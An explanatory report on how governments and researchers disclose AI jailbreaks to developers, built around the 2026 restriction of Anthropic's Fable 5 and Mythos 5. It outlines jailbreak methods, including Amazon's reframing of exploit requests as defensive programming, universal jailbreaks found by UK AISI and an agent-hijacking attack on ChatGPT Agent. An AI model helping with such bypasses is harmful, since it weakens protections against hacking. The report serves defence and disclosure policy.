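# How governments tell AI developers about safety vulnerabilities, and what happens when they withhold the specifics

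## What does it mean to disclose a vulnerability in an AI model?

Vulnerability disclosure means telling the maker of a product about a security flaw so that the maker can fix it before someone exploits it. Programmers and security researchers developed its customs for ordinary software over several decades. AI developers and governments are now applying those customs to large AI models, where the flaw is usually a way to get a model to help with something its developer meant to prevent, such as breaking into a computer network or making a weapon. Outside researchers find many of these flaws. Governments also learn of some, through their own tests and through reports from companies and intelligence agencies. A government that knows of a flaw can tell the developer everything it knows, part of it, or only that a problem exists.

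### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops people from using a model for harm. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, limit who may use the strongest ones, and watch for patterns of misuse. Some also run safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they rate as dangerous.

Classifiers can block harmless requests or miss dangerous ones, and a developer has to choose which mistake it would rather make. When Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block almost every question about biology. Someone who asked what routine blood test results meant could get an answer from a less capable model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could be of real help to someone developing a biological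 weapon, and that dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. A very broad block let people use the model for other subjects while the company worked on a more precise one. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and blocks on biology questions fell by about 85% in its tests.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a basic form in which the user surrounds a forbidden request with additional text and the model answers what it would otherwise refuse. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, users shared a block of text that worked on almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking,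 chemical weapons or sexual content.

Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. If a user gets only requests of this kind past the classifiers, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it a minor jailbreak. The safeguard has failed, but the user has gained nothing dangerous, so two people can agree that a jailbreak works and still disagree about whether it matters.

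Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system with permission. They do some of this themselves, hire outsiders to do more, and give early access to two government bodies: the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Results vary widely. In January 2026, according to CNAS, more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming against one of Anthropic's defensive methods produced no universal jailbreak. In April, UK AISI found one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. If so, developers will need reports of new jailbreaks for as long as they have models on the market.

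### How software security does it

When most people in the field talk about disclosure, they have in mind the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It dates from November 14, 1988, when, according to Communications of the ACM, the US government's defence research agency had just scrambled to deal with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that had spread across the early internet. CERT/CC takes in reports of flaws, passes them to the companies concerned and helps decide when to tell the public.

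Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor (the company responsible for the product) about a flaw privately, and publishing only after there has been time for a fix. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the usual steps. The finder sends the vendor a private report. The vendor checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against the others in its queue. It then develops and tests a fix, and the finder may confirm that the fix works. Finally, the parties publish an advisory, and users install the fix.

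The embargo is the agreed period between the report and the advisory, during which everyone involved keeps the flaw from the public. It is needed because, as CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* explains, knowledge of a flaw can favour attackers when the people running the product have no way to protect themselves. The embargo eventually ends, which puts pressure on the vendor. If a vendor does not answer, CERT/CC tries to warn the firms that build on the vendor's product, sends the vendor a reminder and then publishes anyway.

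Two international standards describe the vendor's side of disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO/IEC, 2020) covers how a vendor communicates with people outside the company. A vendor that follows it has a way to receive reports, acknowledges and tracks them, stays in touch with the people who sent them, and publishes advisories about the remedy. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO/IEC, 2019), covers the work inside the company, which includes verifying the report, developing and releasing the remedy, and following up.

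The two standards require very little of the finder. ISO/IEC 29147 states that there are "no special requirements for acting as a reporter", and its list of possible reporters runs from hobbyists to governments. An annex suggests what information a vendor might request, but only as guidance for the vendor. A government that reports a flaw therefore has the same standing under these rules as a hobbyist. The rules give the vendor a good deal to do once a report arrives, but they don't require the sender to make the report useful. This has seldom been a problem with ordinary finders, since someone who wants a flaw fixed, or wants credit or a reward, has every reason to explain it.

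### Where an AI model differs

A typical software flaw is in particular lines of code, so a programmer can correct them and rerun the attack to confirm that it fails. The weakness behind a jailbreak can rarely be located this way, because the model's behaviour, including which requests it answers and which it refuses, comes from training on enormous amounts of data. CNAS describes the boundary between the two as an approximation that better data can improve but not perfect, and that attackers search for errors.

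Fixes are therefore statistical. The developer retrains the model or a classifier on examples of the attack, then measures how often the attack still succeeds. When Anthropic did this for one reported technique in June 2026, the new classifier blocked the technique over 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. Software patches can have side effects too, but vendors do not normally expect them to block legitimate customers.

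People disagree about how long such fixes take. Google has argued that reporting programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because the remedies need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, reject this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They point out that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two positions are closer than they sound, because making a model resistant in general is slow, while stopping a known technique can be quick. The quick fix, however, depends on someone giving the developer examples.

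A jailbreak prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat those of a rival that built its model separately. In other software, companies that share a flaw have usually built on the same component. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the organisations receiving reports do not by default pass them on. A researcher with a technique that works on five companies' models therefore has to find five channels and fill in five different forms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the secrecy terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes, which pay for reports, leave it unclear whether a finder may tell a second company.

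The same flaw can also spread in a more ordinary way, because one model may underlie dozens of products. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at CERT/CC's parent institute, says that someone who spots a problem in one system is "not looking across all the vendors". Longpre and colleagues built their reporting form partly to address this. Someone who finds a flaw fills in the form once and can send it to several developers and to CERT/CC, which now reviews AI flaws as well as software ones.

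ISO/IEC define a vulnerability as behaviour that violates "an implicit or explicit security policy", so what counts as a flaw depends on the policy. There is little dispute about the policy for a bank's website, where customers must not see each other's accounts. For an AI model, the developer writes the policy, and developers have written very different ones. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36% had no public channel for reports of any kind, and only 11 mentioned jailbreaks in their policies. Three of the 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks and eight ruled them out.

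The vendors gave reasons for their exclusions. Meta did not want reports of behaviour that "cannot consistently be reproduced", which is a real difficulty with systems that can answer the same prompt differently each time. OpenAI mentioned issues that "cannot be fixed directly". Google objected that each jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That argument is sound in traditional computer security, where the usual victim is another user whose data the attacker reaches. It fits poorly with a model that might help someone build a weapon, because the people at risk may never have used the product.

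Policies have changed somewhat since Piao and colleagues collected them in 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that by August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paid for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic had opened a channel where anyone could report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a secrecy agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. There is no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak is, although Anthropic published a draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in July 2026. Longpre and colleagues partly avoid the problem of defining a vulnerability by using the broader word "flaw", which covers breaches of safety policies as well as security policies, whether or not anyone intended harm or has been harmed.

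### Who tells whom

Besides the developer, four kinds of party are involved in disclosure. Outside finders include academics, hobbyists, specialist testing firms and sometimes other technology companies. Testing bodies, chiefly CAISI and UK AISI, examine models by agreement with the developers. Intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency, may come across a technique while watching the people who use it. Regulators can restrict a product, and in the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has turned out to be an important one. BIS and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department, so the department that helps a developer find weaknesses can also penalise the developer for having them.

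Information moves among these parties in several directions, but most writing on disclosure is about what finders tell developers. That channel is unreliable even when the finder wants to help. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then called xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of the model's answers on building a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply.

Developers also report safety problems to governments. In June 2026 Anthropic committed to notifying the relevant US officials when it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to sharing the safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them independently.

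Governments have much less documented practice to follow when they pass information to developers. Some of this sharing is routine and friendly. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and says its specialists have two purposes, to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help leading developers strengthen their systems. A testing body of this kind behaves much like any other finder. But a government may also hold a finding made by someone else, such as a company or an informant who went to officials instead of the developer. The developer then depends on what those officials choose to repeat. Officials may have reasons for silence that an ordinary finder lacks, and they may have the legal power to act on the finding without explaining it.

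A government's disclosure can be anything from a complete file to a single sentence. A full report contains the specific concern, which is the finding and the harm it might allow, and a reproduction, which is the material the developer needs to make the problem happen again. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, in detail. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that in certain conditions let an attacker take remote control of a session and impersonate the user, and built a working attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

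A partial report leaves some of this out. Officials might name the model and the kind of harm they fear but withhold the prompts, or show the developer the model's output without explaining how to elicit it. The value of a partial report depends greatly on which piece is missing.

A bare warning conveys that a problem exists but not what it is. The Commerce Department's letter restricting Fable 5 and the related but less guarded Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026 appears to have been such a warning. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern".

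## What happened when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026?

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5, the heavily guarded version, to the general public. It gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies use the model to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

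Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic, citing worries about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused to let it use the models for all lawful purposes. But White House and intelligence officials had recently been pushing forward a classified contract between Anthropic and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

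On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine new models before release. Compliance is voluntary, and the order gives officials no formal role in approving a release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case.

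### The release and the warning

A source close to Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, says the company notified the government several times of the planned release date, June 9, and that the government did not object. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says it had explicit approval. The Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 itself and found no significant concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

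One official complained to Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, and Anthropic had said at launch that a jailbreak was possible. Before the release, the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. The change on June 11 was that officials heard about an actual jailbreak.

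Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after launch and found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first Glasswing partners. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe what followed as almost an accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

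That version comes from people familiar with Amazon. But an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), which notes that it was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests at the White House's request. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

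At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, and a Reuters source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) said Jassy was "among tech leaders" who raised concerns that week. What the other companies reported is much less clear. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies all found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, but Anthropic wrote on the evening of June 12 that it understood the government had received one potential jailbreak. Either the other companies were passing on the same concern, or they had findings that did not reach Anthropic.

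Amazon probably told Anthropic before it told the government, but nobody has published a date. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and place this before Jassy's calls, without naming a source. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's paper, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic had shared the paper with her privately and that nobody expected an export control. This suggests that Anthropic had the paper before the order arrived. Fable 5 came out on June 9 and Jassy spoke to officials on June 11, so Anthropic had at most about two days' lead, while the fix that finally satisfied the government took more than two weeks.

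### Friday, June 12

At about 1 p.m. Eastern time, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. They cited a threat to national security, but an Anthropic source told Axios that they offered no further details. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the call came at 1:15 p.m. and that Anthropic asked for more information and tried to work out what the concern was.

Anthropic must have learned something about Amazon's bypass over the next few hours, because its representatives described it to the administration later that day. They said that it was relatively simple, that people could get the same results from other models, and that it did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow, according to the Politico reporting that Nolan relays.

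The administration was not persuaded. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei at Trump's direction to tell him a letter was coming, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed an individual licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he gave no reason for the requirement and did not connect the laws to anything Fable 5 had done.

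Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials had not made public the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The public learned the letter's wording from reporters who obtained copies. The New York Times quoted from one that weekend, and Bloomberg followed with a fuller account, which appears in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Bloomberg's account confirmed Anthropic's earlier statement that the letter lacked an explanation.

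Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. The letter's text required licences only for foreigners. But an official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic said in its statement that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one potential narrow jailbreak. The company had also reviewed a report that it "believe[d]" to be the basis of the order, and had checked whether other models could do what the report described. Although the order lacked specifics, Anthropic had a good idea of the government's concern when it wrote the statement. It did not have written confirmation that this idea was right or complete.

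### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem?

The administration's fullest public account came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently stepped down as the White House's AI adviser but still advised the president. On June 13 he wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that Amodei refused and that the administration "reluctantly" issued the export control. Sacks also said that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon but was now calling a way around its guardrails unimportant.

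Anthropic and people close to it dispute nearly every part of this.

| Point in dispute | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| When the talks began | An official told Axios that the administration spoke with the company for hours early on Friday. | A source told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government saw Fable 5 as a security threat. |
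| What officials asked for | Sacks says they asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. | A source told Fox Business that the first call contained only a request to pull the model within 90 minutes. |
| How Anthropic answered | A source told Axios that its position at the outset was "this is not a real issue". | A person briefed on the calls told the New York Times, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the company was happy to discuss the concerns. |
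| Whether it refused a fix | Sacks says Amodei refused. | A source told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. |
| Whether officials could reach Amodei | An official told Fox Business that the company said he was at a wellness retreat. | A source denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch within 15 minutes. |

Almost all the sources for this account spoke anonymously. Sacks used his name, but he was repeating what he had heard from people inside and outside the government, and he presented it as what he believed to be true.

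Some of the disagreement may be over what counts as a refusal. Officials wanted the model offline that afternoon, but Anthropic left it up until the letter came and argued meanwhile that the finding was minor. An official could fairly call that a refusal, though Anthropic could also fairly say that it had never turned down a fix, since it could not have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had "moved to fix or pause access", which suggests that a temporary pause might have been enough. To do that, Anthropic would have had to pause a product that it said had hundreds of millions of users, because of a threat that the callers had not yet described.

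The dispute over timing is harder to dismiss, and no published account settles it. If officials spent hours on the phone with Anthropic early on Friday, the company knew of the problem well before the deadline. If the first call came at 1 p.m., the long and patient effort to win cooperation that officials describe lasted only an afternoon.

### Other reasons for the order

A jailbreak of Fable 5 is an odd reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and was available only to selected organisations. Officials and other unnamed sources gave reporters further reasons, some of which had little to do with Amazon's report.

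The earliest appeared in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the night of the order. An administration official said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps in a few weeks. A better classifier would not have helped harden those systems.

The worry had some basis. KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press story, cites an unnamed US official who said a Mythos model found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems during a test of its abilities that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies. The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* says Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the NSA's chief had described the model breaking into "almost all of our classified systems"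 within hours. Neither story presents the test as the reason for the June 12 order or as a secret finding about Fable 5's safeguards.

The other reported reason was that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026) attributed this to a person familiar with the matter in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, a report for the news site Semafor. Such a group could use the model for hacking or try to copy it by training another model on its answers. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the export controls with the company, and that the company bars the use of its products from within China.

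If Albergotti's source is right, Anthropic could have blocked Amazon's technique completely without knowing that one of the government's concerns remained. But the report relies on a single anonymous source, and the company may already have had some idea of the suspicion. A few weeks earlier, according to a Washington Post story that Herrera and Nolan summarise, Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos. After the administration approved the list, the company disclosed about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

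The White House told Axios that it had first threatened export controls at that point. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off the firm's access without any such threat. It is unclear whether Albergotti's source meant this access. If so, Anthropic knew about the concern and may have thought it was resolved.

Accounts of the NSA's part also differ. The Post reported that the agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, while people familiar with the matter told the New York Times that NSA officials were not involved in the June 12 decision. Both could be true, since the NSA could have argued for controls without taking part in the final decision. Gizmodo cautions that the Post, whose story was anonymously sourced, is owned by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman.

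### What Amazon had found

The Amazon researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and a model from Anthropic's less powerful Opus line on open-source software with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 initially refused, but the researchers got past this by presenting the work as ordinary defensive programming. The model then identified a number of the flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

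Moussouris is the only outside expert known to have read the paper at the time. She runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, and she co-wrote the international ISO and IEC standards on disclosure. She also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She thought the researchers had asked for the kind of help that people defending software need every day, and had not bypassed a guardrail. She also noted that turning the answers into scripts that tested the repairs took several more manual steps. She predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence.

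She was hardly neutral, since Anthropic had chosen her and she signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. An unnamed source complained to Axios that the company had enlisted someone the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". But people with other loyalties supported her central point that the capability was not unusual. Dozens of security professionals signed the same letter. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results. Most of the signers had not seen the paper. Some officials also told the New York Times that an Amazon document about the problem was misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same worrying capabilities.

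Anthropic later tested this, and its June 30 account reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight other models it tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. This is strong evidence that the output in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the report used flaws that were already public or that researchers had planted, and weaker models can handle easy targets. The comparison doesn't show how much further Fable 5 would have gone if someone had applied the same approach to harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and counts it as a minor jailbreak.

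Sacks countered that Fable 5's guardrails were what separated the public from a cyberweapon, so a way through them was serious by definition. The disagreement is over whether a jailbreak should be judged by what it has already produced or by the capabilities the guardrails are meant to block. Anthropic began work on its draft severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google before Fable 5 came back.

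### How the government lifted the controls

The two sides began detailed talks the day after the order. Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, represented the government in calls on Saturday, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic sent its co-founder Tom Brown and its policy chief, Sarah Heck. Technical staff reached Washington on Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that there had also been virtual meetings about specific security issues. Within about three days, the company was having the kind of discussion it says the first call lacked.

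Agreement took longer, and by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, Herrera and Nolan report. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts share Anthropic's doubt that this is possible. Axios describes a crash course in AI safety that involved the Treasury, the White House science office, the NSA and others. Brown and government specialists went line by line through how the models behave under stress.

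Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also causes more false alarms, and Anthropic has not said how many more. The classifier passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic says the answers to the few requests that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Moussouris was therefore wrong that nobody could block the behaviour, at least in the form Amazon described, but right that blocking it would hinder legitimate work. This fix also seems to improve security only slightly, since Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws.

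Anthropic says that government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes insufficient and that the company then had to make more. Both accounts can be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still fail against the one technique at issue. The same official said that the government ran its own tests "once it became apparent" that the issue needed attention, but did not say whether that was before or after the order. If it was before, officials had their own results on June 12 and did not put them in the letter.

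The government first eased its restrictions on June 26, for Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. In a letter to Brown, Lutnick wrote that the two sides had made "significant progress" on "risks associated with the Covered Models" and that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that the letter changed nothing for Fable 5 and that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government. Releasing the model with fewer safeguards first makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who could use it, since Mythos 5 was going back to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in the United States, while Fable 5 was for anyone with an account.

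On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a letter, which Reuters also saw. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments he gave as reasons. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company fell short of its commitments. These conditions cover Anthropic's future conduct and do not mention Amazon's technique or any other specific flaw. Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments the same day.

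Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on July 1. Some US organisations had access to Mythos 5 again, while Anthropic and the government were still discussing access for the remaining partners, including those abroad.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

By then the government had also intervened in the release of a rival's model. On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only as a preview to selected, government-approved partners, then more widely in the following weeks. The request came without an export control or a public letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

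Wingrove and Metz, Sobhan and Axios all cover the restricted release, but none reports a specific reason that officials gave OpenAI or mentions a jailbreak of GPT-5.6. The closest to an explanation is an official's remark to Axios about the Anthropic order. The official said other companies' models were not a threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Any model that reached that level would have to go through the administration, so that the administration could make sure its own systems were ready.

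If that was the reason, officials were reacting to GPT-5.6's capabilities, and OpenAI had no particular flaw to fix. OpenAI was holding daily technical discussions with the government in early July, a source told Axios, but it did not know what was said in Anthropic's talks with the White House and so could not tell what had satisfied officials.

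## What does a developer need to be told in order to fix a problem?

Anthropic could train a classifier against Amazon's technique because it had Amazon's report. Lutnick's letter alone would not have been enough, since it contained nothing engineers could test or train on. Many reports fall between those two, and what a developer can do with one depends on what it contains.

### Levels of detail

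The table lists six pieces of information, roughly in the order they narrow the search. Each row assumes the developer also has everything in the rows above it.

| The report adds | The developer can now | The developer still cannot |
|---|---|---|
| That a problem exists | Ask questions, search its usage logs, attack its own model or withdraw it | Know what to look for, or when to stop looking |
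| The field of harm, such as hacking or biology | Concentrate its red-teaming there and block more requests in that field | Close the gap without also blocking a lot of legitimate work |
| The model and product affected | Test the right set of safeguards and leave other products alone | Tell which safeguard failed |
| The kind of technique | Write attacks of that kind and train a classifier on the ones that succeed | Tell whether it has found the reported attack or a different one |
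| Sample outputs | Judge how dangerous the answers are and compare them with what its own attacks produce | Measure how often the reported attack works |
| A full reproduction with success rates | Repeat the attack, train against it and measure whether the fix works | Be sure that a modified version of the attack will fail |

Knowing only that a problem involves cybersecurity helps a developer less than it might seem, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It prohibits some outright, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks high-risk work that security professionals do every day, such as developing exploits, until it can better limit access to people it trusts. It expects to allow many low-risk requests, though it still blocks a large fraction of them as a precaution. It does not intend to block routine work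 such as debugging.

Searching code for vulnerabilities can fall into either the high-risk or the low-risk group, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. If officials had told Anthropic only that they were worried about Fable 5 finding vulnerabilities, the company could not have known whether a safeguard had failed badly or had let through a request just outside what was allowed. Anthropic could have blocked all such requests to be safe, as it did with biology at Fable 5's launch, but defenders would have lost a tool they use constantly.

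The name of the product matters because versions of a model can have different safeguards. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), only Sol and Terra have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes, and the company trains these separately for each version. A technique that gets past Luna's safeguards may therefore fail against Sol's.

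Sample outputs are good evidence of how much harm a jailbreak could do. Anthropic argued that the June finding was minor because it got the same results when it gave other models the same tasks. However, it is hard to infer the prompt from the outputs, because many prompts can lead to the same answer.

A developer needs to know an attack's success rate because a model can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. If an attack works half the time, a developer who tries it five times has a 3% chance of seeing it fail every time. If it works one time in ten, that chance is 59%, and the developer needs 29 tries to be 95% sure of seeing at least one success. A developer who does not know the rate could easily run a genuine attack a few times, see nothing wrong and close the report.

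To be 95% confident that a fix lets through fewer than 1% of attempts, a developer needs to see about 300 attempts in a row fail, assuming the attempts are independent.

### What full reports have achieved

Most of the public evidence on full reports comes from tests that CAISI and UK AISI ran on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025 and 2026. The quickest repair followed CAISI's report on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, which OpenAI acted on within one business day. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team at first thought the two flaws were useless to attackers because of other protections. The team then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent, which produced the attack that worked about half the time.

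If CAISI had reported its first impression, OpenAI might reasonably have given the flaws the lowest priority. The working attack showed that they were urgent. Part of the attack relied on conventional software flaws that a programmer can correct directly, which probably also sped up the repair. OpenAI does not mention a retest by CAISI.

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biology safeguards took longer. It began in May 2025, continued through the release of GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI responded by changing the product, changing how it enforced its policies or retraining classifiers. One set of problems came from the product's configuration, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and had little to do with the model's training.

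The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI attacked each strengthened version of the safeguards. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker doing this and banned the account.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Government testers found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic patched some of them individually. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic decided that patching that attack would not be enough and restructured the safeguards to address the underlying weakness. It could do this because it had the whole attack and could see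 why it worked. The teams were in daily contact at critical times, and the testers kept receiving newer versions to attack. Anthropic doesn't report how long each fix took or the success rates before and after.

Both companies published these accounts on September 12, 2025, and both had an interest in presenting the partnerships favorably. The government bodies broadly supported the accounts. The AI Security Institute confirmed that it had received in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that are not public. NIST (2025), the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, said that CAISI's research had led to concrete security improvements. Both government bodies referred readers to the companies' posts for the specifics.

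The results from 2026 are less encouraging. The universal jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long sessions where the model carries out a task step by step. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but the version it then gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final set-up worked. OpenAI had all the detail a developer could want in a report, but it published its account of the model's safety without that confirmation.

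GPT-5.6, which was released more widely in July, went through several rounds of attacks and fixes. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and these jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that UK AISI reported. UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

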